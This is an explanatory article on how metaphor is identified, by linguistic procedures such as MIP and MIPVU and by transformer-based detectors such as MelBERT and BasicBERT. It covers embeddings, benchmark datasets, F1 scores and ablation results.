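# Figurative Meaning in a Language Model's Word Embeddings, With and Without the Sentence

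## Metaphor, basic meaning and contextual embeddings

A metaphor describes one thing with a word whose more concrete meaning applies to something else. In "Don't twist my words", "twist" means to distort what the speaker intended, while in "twist the wire" it means to turn something out of shape. Transformer language models, the family of neural networks that includes BERT and the GPT models, represent each word of a text as a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers. Such a model computes one vector for "twist" inside the sentence and another for "twist" alone. Comparing the two is a natural idea because linguists identify metaphor in a similar way, by comparing a word's meaning in context with a more basic meaning it has elsewhere. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the difference between literal and figurative use those vectors hold, and how much a program gains from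 outside help such as a dictionary.

The "twist" example comes from *MelBERT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which presents a metaphor detector built around this comparison. The detector draws on two older accounts of what makes a word metaphorical, which agree about "twist" but disagree about many other words.

### Two ways to identify a metaphor

Metaphor researchers long relied on intuition, and their intuitions differed. The Pragglejaz Group (2007), in *MIP*, wrote down an explicit method, the Metaphor Identification Procedure:

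1. Read the whole text to get its general meaning.
2. Divide it into lexical units, which are mostly single words.
3. For each unit, (a) establish its meaning in this context; (b) decide whether it has a more basic present-day meaning in other contexts; and (c) if it has one, decide whether the contextual meaning contrasts with the basic meaning and a reader can understand it by comparison with the basic meaning.
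4. If the answer to (c) is yes, mark the unit as metaphorical.

For "twist", step 3a gives "distort the intended meaning" and step 3b gives the physical bending. The two meanings contrast, and we can easily understand misrepresenting a statement by comparison with bending an object, so the word is a metaphor. The comparison requirement in step 3c rules out many candidates. The group analyzed a newspaper sentence that begins "For years, Sonia Gandhi has struggled to convince Indians". "For" marks duration here and has a more basic use that introduces a recipient ("a cup of tea for you"), but the analysts could find no way to understand duration by comparison with receiving, so they left it unmarked. They marked 6 of the sentence's 27 units, including "struggled", whose basic meaning is a physical fight. An unmarked word may still be nonliteral, such as a metonymy (a word standing for something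 associated with it) or an exaggeration.

The Pragglejaz Group says that basic meanings tend to be more concrete, related to bodily action, more precise and historically older, but are not necessarily the most frequent. These criteria can conflict. "Fit" in the sense of "suitable" goes back to medieval English, while the athletic sense is first recorded in 1869. The group still chose the athletic sense as basic because people experience health and strength physically.

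Trained people applying the procedure agree fairly well, but far from perfectly. Six analysts independently marked a news article of 676 words and a conversation of 668. They were unanimous on about 85% of the words, mostly ones that all six left unmarked. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.72 for the article and 0.62 for the conversation by one method, and 0.70 and 0.56 by another. Values between 0.60 and 0.80 are commonly considered only marginally reliable. In the article, the number of words each analyst marked ranged from 78 to 125. The analysts had not yet discussed their decisions, which usually settles the simple errors, but these figures give a sense of how many borderline cases there are for a detector to get "wrong".

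The largest metaphor datasets follow an extended version called MIPVU, after the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam. Steen, Dorst and colleagues (2019), in *MIPVU*, define a basic meaning as one that is more concrete, specific and human-oriented in contemporary use, and they require a general dictionary to list it. They do not routinely check a word's history. Two meanings count as distinct if the dictionary numbers them separately. MIPVU also keeps comparisons within one grammatical category. The Pragglejaz Group allowed the verb in "He squirreled away their savings" to contrast with the animal, but MIPVU normally requires a verb to contrast with another sense of the verb. A metaphorical use of the verb "twist" can therefore be compared with the verb's physical sense, but not with the noun in "a twist of lemon". Annotators who cannot decide whether a use is metaphorical keep it among the metaphorical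 uses.

MIPVU also covers figures that the older procedure leaves out. One is direct metaphor. *When is a Metaphor Actually Novel?* (Reimann and Scheffler, 2024) gives the example "This tree stands like a proud man". "Proud" and "man" keep their most basic meanings, but MIPVU marks them because the sentence maps a person onto a tree. Another is implicit metaphor, as when "it" refers back to a metaphorical "step". The marked words in both cases do not shift away from a basic meaning, so a detector that relies only on such a shift will miss them.

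The second account, selectional preference violation (SPV), is based on a word's neighbours. It goes back to Yorick Wilks's work in the 1970s on programs that analyse sentences, in which verbs have preferences about the words around them. Fass and Wilks (1983), in *Preference Semantics, Ill-Formedness, and Metaphor*, define "drink" as an action preferably done by animate things to liquids. "The car drank gasoline" satisfies the preference for a liquid object but violates the preference for an animate subject. Similarly, "twist" goes with things that bend, which words do not.

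A violated preference may indicate the wrong word sense rather than a metaphor. In "The policeman interrogated the crook", reading "crook" as a shepherd's staff violates a preference of "interrogate", but the word should be read as "criminal". Fass and Wilks therefore have the program produce every reading and keep the one that satisfies the most preferences. It accepts a violation as a possible metaphor only when no other reading does better. This method can still fail on sentences such as "That chopper drinks gasoline", where "chopper" could mean an axe or a helicopter. Both are inanimate, so counting violations cannot distinguish the two readings.

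MIP and SPV can disagree when a program learns its preferences from text. Haagsma and Bjerva (2016), in *Detecting novel metaphor using selectional preference information*, counted how often verbs occur with particular subjects and objects in about 1.6 billion words of Wikipedia. These counts measure how frequent a pairing is, whereas MIP depends on which sense of a word is more basic. The program can therefore flag a rare literal pairing, such as "evoke" with "exhilaration", and miss a common metaphor. If people in some corpus twist words, facts and arguments more often than they twist wire, "words" is an ordinary object of "twist", and SPV computed from counts would not flag the pairing. MIP would still mark the verb as metaphorical because its physical sense is more basic.

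### Conventional and novel metaphor

The metaphors that SPV tends to miss are mostly conventional, meaning they are so established that dictionaries list them as senses. Hall Maudslay and Teufel (2022), in *Metaphorical Polysemy Detection*, contrast "The government has come under attack" with "The government torpedoed the housing bill". WordNet, a large electronic dictionary of English, has a sense of "attack" for fierce criticism but no sense of "torpedoed" that applies to legislation, so they class the second as a novel metaphor. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) gives "The arrested water" as another novel metaphor, while "twist" in "Don't twist my words" is conventional.

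A metaphor can be conventional without being dead. "Grasp" in the sense of "understand" is thoroughly conventional, but its physical sense is still in use and the link between the two senses is clear, so it counts as metaphorical under MIP. "Pedigree", by contrast, began as a comparison between a family tree and a crane's foot, and the Pragglejaz Group call it dead because speakers no longer know the comparison.

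Conventional and novel metaphors pose different problems for a language model. The figurative meaning of a conventional metaphor is one of the word's known senses and appears many times in the training data. Interpreting it is therefore close to word sense disambiguation, which means choosing the sense a word has in a given sentence. A novel metaphor doesn't use a known sense, so the model has to work out the meaning from the sentence. Haagsma and Bjerva argue for treating these as separate tasks. A good score on one is weak evidence that a model can do the other.

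Researchers also disagree about which metaphors are novel. Reimann and Scheffler checked metaphors from the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus, the largest of the annotated collections, against a dictionary and found 421 whose contextual meaning it did not list. When they instead applied a cutoff to novelty scores collected earlier from crowdworkers, they got 536, and the two sets differ a good deal. The dictionary has no entry for "pollution" meaning pornography, but that use has a low novelty score of 0.103 on a scale from −1 to 1. "Gripped" in a sentence about an atmosphere that gripped corporate life scores 0.545, although the dictionary lists that meaning. The two occurrences of "block" in "block by block" received 0.176 and −0.029. The scores fall as words become more common (a rank correlation of about −0.6 with frequency in the corpus's training portion), so they seem to partly measure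 how rare a word is rather than how new its use is.

### From a word to its vectors

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table of vectors. The entry for "twist" is the same in every sentence, so it is a static embedding, like the word vectors of older systems such as GloVe. The model typically combines this entry with information about the token's position and passes the result through a stack of layers. The base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, have 12 layers and use vectors of 768 numbers.

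Each layer updates every token's vector in two steps. The first, attention, brings in information from other positions. Leaving out some details (several attention operations run in parallel, and the model rescales vectors along the way), the update for position *i* is

*h*ᵢ ← *h*ᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *V h*ⱼ

where *h*ᵢ is the current vector at position *i*, *V* is a matrix of learned weights, and αᵢⱼ says how much position *j* contributes. The model computes the αᵢⱼ from the vectors themselves and scales them so that they sum to 1 over *j*. If the weight from "twist" to "words" is large, the vector for "twist" takes in a good deal of information from "words". In the second step a small network transforms each vector separately. The next layer then starts from vectors that already mix in some context, and after a few layers the vector at "twist" reflects relations among the other words as well.

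The contextual embedding is the vector the model produces at the target word's position when it processes the whole sentence. Every layer produces one, so an experiment has to specify the layer. To get the isolated embedding, researchers give the same model the word "twist" without a sentence, usually between the markers that open and close an input. If the tokeniser splits a word into pieces, researchers commonly average their vectors. An isolated embedding differs from the table entry because it has been through all the layers, but like a static embedding, it is always the same for a given word in a given model.

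Whether the isolated embedding represents the word's basic meaning depends on how "basic" is defined. Without a sentence, the vector can reflect only what the model learned about "twist" across its training text, and there is no obvious reason why the concrete sense should dominate. Hall Maudslay and Teufel make this objection to static embeddings, with MelBERT among their examples. Such vectors mainly encode a word's most frequent sense when one sense is much more frequent than the rest, and the basic sense is often a different one. A smaller difficulty is that "twist" by itself could be a noun or a verb, while MIPVU would compare only verb with verb.

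The type of transformer determines how much of the sentence a contextual embedding can reflect. In an encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, each position can draw on both earlier and later positions. In "Don't twist my words", the vector for "twist" can therefore depend on "words", the one word that shows the use is figurative. A decoder, the type behind GPT and most text-generating models, learns to predict the next token, so its attention covers only the current position and earlier ones. Its vector for "twist" is computed from "Don't" and "twist" and is identical in "Don't twist my words" and "Don't twist my arm". Only its vectors for "words" and any later tokens can reflect both "twist" and "words". In "My words are easy to twist", the decoder's vector for "twist" can reflect "words" because "words" comes first. A weak result for a decoder's vector at the target word may therefore show only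 that the experimenter took the vector from too early in the sentence.

### Comparing vectors and scoring detectors

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. A single cosine is weak evidence of metaphor. The contextual and isolated vectors of "twist" may differ because the use is figurative, but also because the sentence fixes the part of speech, or just because one vector was computed with a sentence and the other without. A useful test needs a comparison, for instance with the same verb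 in a literal sentence.

Many experiments train a classifier on the vectors instead of comparing them by cosine. Some keep the language model frozen, with its weights unchanged, and train only a small classifier, called a probe, on labelled examples. Others fine-tune the model, which means they continue training its own weights on metaphor labels. Success with a frozen model gives some evidence of what the vectors held before the model was trained on metaphor labels. After fine-tuning, the vectors partly reflect those labels, so a high score shows what the model can learn.

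Detectors usually report F1 for the metaphorical class. Precision is the share of words labelled metaphorical that really are metaphorical, recall is the share of the true metaphors that the detector finds, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Accuracy would be misleading on running text, where most words are literal. If 12.4% of the words in a text are metaphors, a program that labels every word literal is 87.6% accurate but finds no metaphors. F1 can also mislead, because its baseline rises with the share of metaphors. A program that labels every word metaphorical has perfect recall, and its precision equals that share. Its F1 is 22.1% on the same text, but 66.7% on a text where half the words are metaphors.

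### The datasets

The last column of the table gives that floor for each dataset. The sizes and shares come from Choi and colleagues, except those for LCC, which come from *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models* (Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh, 2022).

| Dataset | Labelled words | Metaphorical | Annotation | F1 if all labelled metaphorical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUA-18 | 116,622 training; 38,628 validation; 50,175 test | 11.2%; 11.6%; 12.4% | MIPVU, words of all classes | 22.1% (test) |
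| VUA-20 | 160,154 training; 22,196 test | 12.0%; 17.9% | MIPVU, a selection of words | 30.4% (test) |
| VUA Verbs | 5,873 test | 30% | MIPVU, verbs only | 46.2% |
| MOH-X | 647 | 48.7% | Verbs in WordNet sentences, metaphorical or literal | 65.5% |
| TroFi | 3,737 | 43.5% | Verbs in *Wall Street Journal* text, literal or nonliteral | 60.6% |
| LCC (English) | 40,138 after balancing | 50% by construction | Graded from 0 to 3 | 66.7% |

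The three VUA sets come from the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus, which contains news, academic writing, fiction and conversation. MIPVU defines metaphor broadly. It counts between 33% and 45% of the corpus's prepositions as metaphorical, depending on the type of text, often because a spatial word such as "in" refers to time ("in July"). Novel metaphors are scarce. Reimann and Scheffler found 421, compared with roughly 23,000 metaphorical words in VUA-20, or about 2%. In practice, a VUA score therefore measures performance on conventional metaphor. The same is probably true of MOH-X, since its sentences come from a dictionary.

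TroFi covers only 51 verbs and uses a looser criterion, whether a use is literal or not. Its examples include traders who "absorbed" losses and bodies that absorb vitamins. LCC, drawn mostly from web pages and news, has versions in English, Spanish, Russian and Farsi. Its scale runs from 0 for no metaphor to 3 for a clear one, but the score combines several factors, including how vivid the language is and how common the metaphor is, so a low score does not simply mean "conventional". Aghazadeh and colleagues counted 0 as literal, dropped the unclear cases around 1 and treated the rest as metaphors. They also balanced their versions of TroFi and the VUA data to half metaphor, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. Their figures are not comparable with F1 scores on the unbalanced sets.

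### Three claims about "capturing" figurative meaning

When researchers report that a model's vectors capture figurative meaning, they may be claiming any of three things. The weakest is that a classifier can use the vector to tell figurative from literal use, which is what detectors and probes measure. Such a classifier would label "twist" metaphorical in "Don't twist my words" and literal in "Don't twist the wire". It can succeed without representing what the figurative expression means, for example by learning that physical verbs with abstract objects are usually labeled metaphorical, or that certain verbs nearly always are.

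A stronger claim is that the vector represents what the figure means, so that "twist" in the sentence lies nearer to "distort" or "misrepresent" than to "bend". Hall Maudslay and Teufel give a reason not to infer this from accurate metaphor detection. They ran their own version of MelBERT on a corpus in which each word is tagged with its WordNet sense. For a conventional metaphor, the detector's label should depend only on the sense, so every occurrence of a sense should get the same label. Among senses that occurred more than once, 31.8% were labelled inconsistently. For example, the detector labelled "adopted" metaphorical in "adopted the principle" but literal where a government programme was adopted, though the sense is the same. The rate was 49.3% for senses with 15 or more occurrences, but some of that rise is expected because more occurrences give more chances for a single error. Hall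 Maudslay and Teufel conclude that the detector fails to establish the word's meaning in context. That is plausible, though the vectors might represent the right sense and the classifier on top might use it badly. Testing the stronger claim requires comparing meanings directly.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the information when it predicts or generates text. A probe might recover "figurative" from the vector for "twist" even if nothing later in the network depended on that part of the vector. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change or remove the relevant part of the computation while the model runs. If the model still writes about misquotation exactly as before, it was not relying on what the probe found.

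## MelBERT: comparing a word's vector in its sentence with its vector alone

Before MelBERT, Mao, Lin and Guerin (2019) made a similar comparison with older kinds of vectors in *End-to-End Sequential Metaphor Identification Inspired by Linguistic Theories*. They built one detector based on MIP and another based on SPV to test whether either would improve on a network designed without metaphor theory. Their running example, from Wilks, is "my car drinks gasoline". In context "drinks" means consuming too much, while its literal meaning is taking a liquid into the mouth.

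The MIP detector, RNN_HG, gives its classifier one vector for each of these meanings. The contextual vector comes from a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence word by word in both directions, so its state at "drinks" depends on "car" and "gasoline". The literal vector is the static GloVe embedding of "drinks". Mao and colleagues chose GloVe because they expected it to reflect a word's most common sense, and literal uses outnumber metaphorical ones in ordinary text overall. For individual words, though, the metaphorical use can be more common, as Hall Maudslay and Teufel's objection to static embeddings implies.

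On the VUA-18 test set, RNN_HG, the MIP detector, reached an F1 of 74.0 out of 100. RNN_ELMo, a similar network that classifies from the BiLSTM state alone, reached 72.6. The SPV detector, which compares the state at the target word with the states of nearby words, reached 74.3. The two new detectors gave the same label to 96.3% of the words. Where they differed, the MIP detector's errors were mostly missed metaphors, while the SPV detector's were mostly literal words labeled as metaphors. Mao and colleagues suspect that the misses come from conventional metaphors, which are so common in GloVe's training text that a word's supposedly literal vector already resembles its figurative use.

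RNN_ELMo had the GloVe vectors too, as part of the BiLSTM's input. The 1.4 points that RNN_HG gained therefore can't come from new information about the word, only from giving the classifier direct access to the GloVe vector. There isn't much the classifier can do with that vector, because it is a single linear layer. Writing *h* for the BiLSTM state and *e* for the GloVe vector, its decision depends on a score of the form

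score = *w*₁ · *h* + *w*₂ · *e* + *b*

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are learned. The middle term is one number, and it is the same for "drinks" in every sentence. It can make the network quicker or slower to call "drinks" metaphorical, but whatever separates "my car drinks gasoline" from "my dog drinks water" has to come from *h*. This still allows a weak kind of comparison. If both vectors encode how concrete a meaning is, the layer can subtract one value from the other and treat a large drop in concreteness as a sign of metaphor. But the middle term could just as well record how often "drinks" was metaphorical in the training data.

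Mao and colleagues also tried adding the two vectors instead of joining them end to end. F1 fell by 0.3 to 0.9 points on their four test sets, and they concluded that joining the vectors highlights the contrast between them. The evidence for this is thin, because they also had to shrink the BiLSTM state from 512 numbers to 300 to make the lengths match. Adding the vectors also forces the classifier to apply the same weights to both, so it can't subtract one from the other.

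### How MelBERT works

MelBERT takes both vectors from RoBERTa. It runs the encoder twice for each target word, once on the sentence and once on the word alone. For "twist" in "Don't twist my words", the steps are:

1. **Encode the sentence.** The input is the sentence between an opening and a closing marker, followed by the target's part of speech. Extra input vectors flag "twist" as the target and the rest of its clause as local context. MelBERT finds clauses by looking for commas, so here the whole sentence counts as one. From RoBERTa's output it keeps two vectors: *s*, at the opening marker, which serves as a summary of the sentence, and *c*, at "twist", which is the contextual embedding.
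2. **Encode the word.** The input is just "twist" between two markers. The output at "twist" is the isolated embedding, *a* (for "alone").
3. **Apply the MIP part.** MelBERT joins *c* and *a* into one list of 1,536 numbers and passes it through a small network *f*, giving *m* = *f*([*c*; *a*]).
4. **Apply the SPV part.** A second small network, *g*, does the same with the sentence vector and the contextual embedding, giving *p* = *g*([*s*; *c*]).
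5. **Combine them.** The prediction is ŷ = σ(*w* · [*m*; *p*] + *b*), where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means "metaphorical".

The vector *c* should reflect the meaning "distort what someone meant", *a* should reflect bending, and *f* should capture the difference between them. Similarly, *s* should reflect a sentence about speech, and *g* should capture that "twist" is unusual there. In "Don't twist the wire", *a* would be the same, but *c* should be closer to *a*. The part-of-speech tag is supplied only with the sentence, so *a* does not distinguish the verb "twist" from the noun.

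Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error between its predictions and the correct labels for the target words, but does not directly specify these roles. It also fine-tunes RoBERTa, so a trained MelBERT's embedding of a word alone differs from the original RoBERTa's.

Two simpler detectors lack MelBERT's separate pass for the word alone. RoBERTa_SEQ encodes only the sentence, with the target word marked, and classifies from *c*. RoBERTa_BASE takes both the word and the sentence, but as a single input, so attention can mix the two from the first layer on. Choi and colleagues argue that this mixing can add noise, and that separate passes keep the contextual and isolated meanings apart.

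### Benchmark scores

The table gives F1 for these detectors and for two versions of MelBERT, each with one part removed. Choi and colleagues trained separate models for VUA-18 and VUA-20, and applied the VUA-20 models to MOH-X and TroFi without further training. The last row gives the floor for each test set.

| Detector | What the classifier uses | VUA-18 | VUA-20 | MOH-X | TroFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
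| MelBERT | *s*, *c* and *a* | 78.5 | 72.3 | 79.2 | 62.0 |
| MelBERT without SPV | *c* and *a* | 77.9 | 71.7 | – | – |
| RoBERTa_SEQ | *c* | 77.5 | 71.4 | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| RoBERTa_BASE | word and sentence read together | 77.1 | 71.2 | 78.4 | 62.9 |
| MelBERT without MIP | *s* and *c* | 76.7 | 71.1 | – | – |
| Everything labelled metaphorical | nothing | 22.1 | 30.4 | 65.5 | 60.6 |

These were leading results in 2021. MelBERT beat the next best single model, RoBERTa_SEQ, by small but statistically significant margins of 1.0 point on VUA-18 and 0.9 points on VUA-20. RoBERTa_SEQ scores 3.5 points above RNN_HG on VUA-18 without any MIP comparison, so most of the improvement since RNN_HG came from replacing the recurrent network with a fine-tuned transformer.

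MelBERT's advantage over RoBERTa_SEQ is in recall. On VUA-18, it finds 76.9% of the metaphors, compared with 74.9% for RoBERTa_SEQ, with almost the same precision. The test set has about 6,200 metaphorical words, so MelBERT finds roughly 120 more. Its F1 is about 4 points higher for nouns (70.7 against 66.6) and adverbs (74.6 against 70.1), but only 0.3 points higher for verbs. On the separate VUA Verbs test set, the gain was 1.5 points. On news text, MelBERT scores slightly worse than RoBERTa_SEQ.

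Later reruns show roughly how stable these scores are. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Metaphor Detection with Effective Context Denoising*, ran the original MelBERT code with the original settings and got 77.9 on VUA-18 and 72.2 on VUA-20. Their VUA-18 score is 0.6 points below the published one, a gap more than half the size of MelBERT's lead over RoBERTa_SEQ. Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann (2026), in *Not all ANIMALs are equal*, retrained MelBERT on VUA-18 and got 78.2.

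Otmakhova and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.0, by giving them the MIP steps as instructions and no labelled examples. Both beat MelBERT on MOH-X, scoring 84.9 and 82.2 against its 80.6, but they scored only 34.1 and 33.0 on VUA-18. Otmakhova and colleagues say that the models label too many words as metaphors, but the models also missed most of the real ones, with recall of 39% and 30%. The low VUA-18 scores are probably due in part to MIPVU's broad definition of metaphor, which MelBERT has learned from over 100,000 labelled words. VUA-18 scores therefore partly measure familiarity with MIPVU, so a low score does not show that a model fails to understand metaphor.

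In the transfer tests, which check how well training carries over to other data, MelBERT still leads on MOH-X, but only by 0.5 points over RoBERTa_SEQ. On TroFi, RoBERTa_BASE scores 62.9 and MelBERT 62.0, so keeping the word and sentence apart gave no advantage there. All the TroFi scores are close to the floor of 60.6, where differences of a point or two in F1 mean little. The detectors do detect some nonliteral use, since 53.4% of the verbs that MelBERT labels metaphorical are nonliteral, compared with 43.5% of the verbs in the dataset.

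Choi and colleagues blame TroFi's longer and more complicated sentences. Its looser criterion for nonliteral use probably matters too. RNN_HG, an older and weaker network, scored 72.2 when Mao and colleagues trained and tested it on different parts of TroFi. The comparison is unfair because RNN_HG learned TroFi's labels and saw its 51 verbs in training, but it suggests that sentence length is not the main obstacle.

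### Removing each part

Choi and colleagues tested how much each part of MelBERT matters by removing one at a time and retraining. Removing the MIP part, and with it the isolated vector, lowered F1 by 1.8 points on VUA-18 and 1.2 on VUA-20, while removing the SPV part lowered it by 0.6 on both. They conclude that comparing the contextual and isolated vectors contributes more to MelBERT's performance than comparing the word with its sentence.

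The size of that contribution depends heavily on the baseline. MelBERT without MIP has the contextual embedding, which is all that RoBERTa_SEQ uses, and the sentence vector as well, yet it scores lower than RoBERTa_SEQ by 0.8 points on VUA-18 and 0.3 on VUA-20. Some of the 1.8-point drop may therefore come from a weakness in the reduced network rather than the loss of the isolated vector. Comparing RoBERTa_SEQ with MelBERT without SPV seems fairer, because the main difference is that the second uses *a* as well as *c*. In that comparison, the isolated vector adds 0.4 points on VUA-18 and 0.3 on VUA-20.

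Gains this small could easily be noise. Choi and colleagues averaged five training runs for each result but reported no significance test for this pair. *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser, 2026) gives a rough guide to how much runs vary. It used ten random seeds to train a RoBERTa that classifies from the contextual vector alone. The model's F1 on verbs ranged from 70.6 to 73.4, with a standard deviation of 0.9. If MelBERT's runs varied as much, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.6. MelBERT's runs probably vary less, since VUA-18 has a much larger test set, but a difference of 0.4 would still be hard to distinguish from zero.

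The effect of the sentence vector *s* is just as hard to assess. Adding *s* to *c* and *a* raises the VUA-18 score by 0.6, but a network with *s* and *c* does worse than one with *c* alone. The reason is unclear. The contextual embedding already draws on the whole sentence, so *s* may add little information while making it easier for the network to fit quirks of the training data.

A Chinese version of MelBERT gives further reason to doubt that SPV helps. Wu (2026), in *A Reproducible Multi-Architecture Baseline for Token-Level Chinese Metaphor Identification*, replaced the isolated embedding with a vector computed from the word's dictionary definition. Averaged over five runs, the full network scored 72.7, the version without SPV 72.8 and a plain RoBERTa 71.4. Wu attributes SPV's failure to help to the prevalence of conventional metaphor, which also dominates the English VUA data.

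### Where the reduced versions fail

Choi and colleagues list sentences that the full MelBERT labels correctly and a reduced version gets wrong. Without MIP, the network misses metaphorical uses of common words with many meanings, as in "Do you feel better now?", "So who's covering tomorrow?" and "I know, what is going on!". These are conventional uses, which SPV tends to miss because a word like "feel" is not unusual next to "better".

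The version without MIP also performs poorly on sentences with several metaphors. The words around the target are then figurative too, so they may not clash with it. Mao and colleagues' earlier detectors had a similar problem. In "When Cupid shot his dart He shot it at your heart", the annotators marked almost every word as metaphorical, but both detectors found only "heart".

Without SPV, the errors include "Manchester is not alone" and "Oh you rotten old pig, you've been sick". Choi and colleagues connect this group with personification, where the target word can keep something close to its literal meaning. "Alone" means much the same for a city as for a person, and the metaphor lies in applying it to a city. The "pig" example instead applies an animal word to a person, but a pig can also be old and sick, so most of the sentence fits the literal reading. In such cases *c* may stay close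 to *a*, leaving little difference for the MIP part to detect.

The full network also fails on some borderline cases, such as the heading "Way of the World: Farming notes". These examples make it plausible that each part of the network does the job it was designed for, but Choi and colleagues selected them by hand, and they do not show how common each type of error is.

### A reference point or a label for the word?

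It is tempting to conclude from MelBERT's scores that it detects metaphors by measuring how far a word has moved from its basic meaning. The architecture does not guarantee this. MelBERT never computes a cosine or any other distance between *c* and *a*. It joins them and lets training determine what *f* does with the result. There are at least two ways the isolated vector could help:

- **As a reference point.** The network checks whether the meaning in *c* differs from the meaning in *a*. This is the MIP interpretation.
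- **As a label for the word.** The network uses *a* to recognise which word it is dealing with, and recalls how often that word was metaphorical in training. The vector's meaning is then irrelevant, and any fixed code for "twist" would do.

Choi and colleagues ran no experiment that separates comparing the two vectors from recognising words that are often metaphorical, since removing the MIP part removes both. The design shows only what the network could learn. They describe *f* as a multilayer perceptron, which normally includes a nonlinear step, so it can learn a distance between the vectors. Its first layer computes *A c* + *B a*, where *A* and *B* are learned matrices. If training makes *B* equal to −*A*, the result is *A*(*c* − *a*), and the nonlinear step can help turn that difference into a measure of its size. But nothing in the training objective favours this over a *B* that picks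 out words that are often metaphorical. If *f* and *g* contained no nonlinear step, MelBERT would have the same limitation as RNN_HG, because the isolated vector would contribute one fixed number per word, identical in "Don't twist my words" and "Don't twist the wire".

The error examples don't show whether the network compares meanings. In the verb training data that Kurtyigit and colleagues used, also from the VU Amsterdam corpus, 82% of the uses of "feel" are metaphorical. A network that labelled every "feel" metaphorical would be right about "Do you feel better now?" without comparing any meanings. "Go" fits this explanation less well, because only 22% of its uses are metaphorical, though the network could have learned "going on" as a phrase.

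One argument against the second explanation is that *c* also identifies the word. It starts from the word's table entry, and the layers above are unlikely to remove all information about the word. The detector that Kurtyigit and colleagues trained on contextual vectors alone scored 81.7 on verbs it had seen in training and 67.2 on verbs withheld from training, so it was probably using word identity without any isolated vector. MelBERT's extra vector would then mostly repeat information already available to the classifier. That may be why it adds so little over RoBERTa_SEQ, although *a* could still help by identifying the word in a form unaffected by the sentence.

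A direct test would replace each isolated vector with a random one, fixed for each word, and retrain. The random vectors would identify words just as well but contain no meaning. If F1 stayed the same, that would count against the reference-point explanation. Another test would skip the retraining and give the trained network the isolated vector of a different word with a similar rate of metaphor in the training data. A network that relies on that rate should be largely unaffected, while one that compares meanings should make more mistakes.

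Otmakhova and colleagues argue that the vector for "flooded" without a sentence is a poor literal reference because it mixes the literal sense with uses such as immigrants flooding a city. Their detector blends it with a vector for the concrete domain that a separate classifier predicts for the word, in this case WATER. If MelBERT's isolated vector worked mainly as a reference point, a more literal one should improve the score. The score fell from 78.2 to 76.7 on VUA-18, but rose from 80.6 to 81.4 on MOH-X and from 63.1 to 63.4 on TroFi. We would expect roughly this pattern if the unblended vector helped by identifying words whose labels the network had learned in training, since those labels are most useful on test data from the training corpus. But the domain classifier's mistakes could also explain the drop on VUA-18, and the gains on the other two sets are too small to be strong evidence.

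## BasicBERT: does the vector of a word alone hold its basic meaning?

MIP compares a word's meaning in context with its basic meaning. MelBERT uses the vector of the word alone in place of the basic meaning, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Metaphor Detection via Explicit Basic Meanings Modelling* that the two are different. They argue that this vector, like a GloVe vector, is roughly an average of the word's senses, weighted by how often each occurs. Like Hall Maudslay and Teufel, they see a problem when the basic sense is not the most common one.

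Their main example is "back", whose basic meaning they take to be the rear of the human body. In SemCor, a collection of text tagged with word senses, the most frequent senses of "back" concern a former place or travelling backward. The basic meaning of "see" is to look, but they say uses like "I see why you are angry" are more common. The senses of "get" in SemCor are almost equally frequent, so an average would not represent any of them well.

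"Back" is an imperfect example. MIPVU normally compares an adverb only with other senses of the adverb, so the body part would not be the basic meaning of "back" in "go back". This still doesn't support using the isolated vector as the basic meaning, because the vector is the same for the adverb and the noun.

### Is the vector an average of senses?

For static embeddings, the averaging claim has a good theoretical basis. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, consider words such as "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. With just these two senses, their result is

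*v*(tie) ≈ α *v*(clothing) + (1 − α) *v*(match)

where α is the share of occurrences that have the clothing sense. The vectors on the right are the ones the senses would get if someone relabelled every "tie" in the corpus by sense and trained a separate vector for each.

The proof uses a simplified model of text in which each short stretch has a topic, represented by a vector. The better a word's vector matches the topic vector, the more likely the word is to appear. Under this model, a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear transformation of the average of its neighbours' vectors. A share α of those neighbours come from sentences about clothing and the rest from sentences about matches, and the linear transformation preserves these proportions. To test the result, Arora and colleagues created ambiguous words by merging random pairs of words into single tokens. With 1,000 merged pairs,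 the GloVe vectors of the merged tokens had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted vectors. With 30,000 pairs, the average fell to 0.77.

The result applies to the GloVe vectors in Mao and colleagues' detector, but not to MelBERT's isolated vectors, which have been through all of RoBERTa's layers. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) notes that a transformer's computation need not follow the averaging formula. Given "back" with no sentence, it might produce a blend of the word's senses, a vector for one sense, or a vector unlike any of them. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) offers weak evidence for a blend. It reports that in the ambiguous sentence "She has the lead", BERT's vector for "lead" was slightly closer to the "advantage" meaning than to the metal. A weighted average would give a slight lean like this, but most readers would probably lean the same way, so the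 sentence is a poor substitute for no context.

### Building a vector from literal sentences

Li and colleagues' detector, BasicBERT, keeps both parts of MelBERT and adds a third comparison:

1. **Encode the target sentence.** As in MelBERT, RoBERTa gives a contextual embedding *c* at the target word.
2. **Find literal examples.** BasicBERT samples training sentences in which annotators labelled the same word literal.
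3. **Average them.** It encodes each example, takes the vector at the word, and averages these vectors to get a basic vector *b*.
4. **Compare.** It joins *c* and *b* and passes them through a learned layer. The final prediction combines the result with the outputs of the two MelBERT parts.

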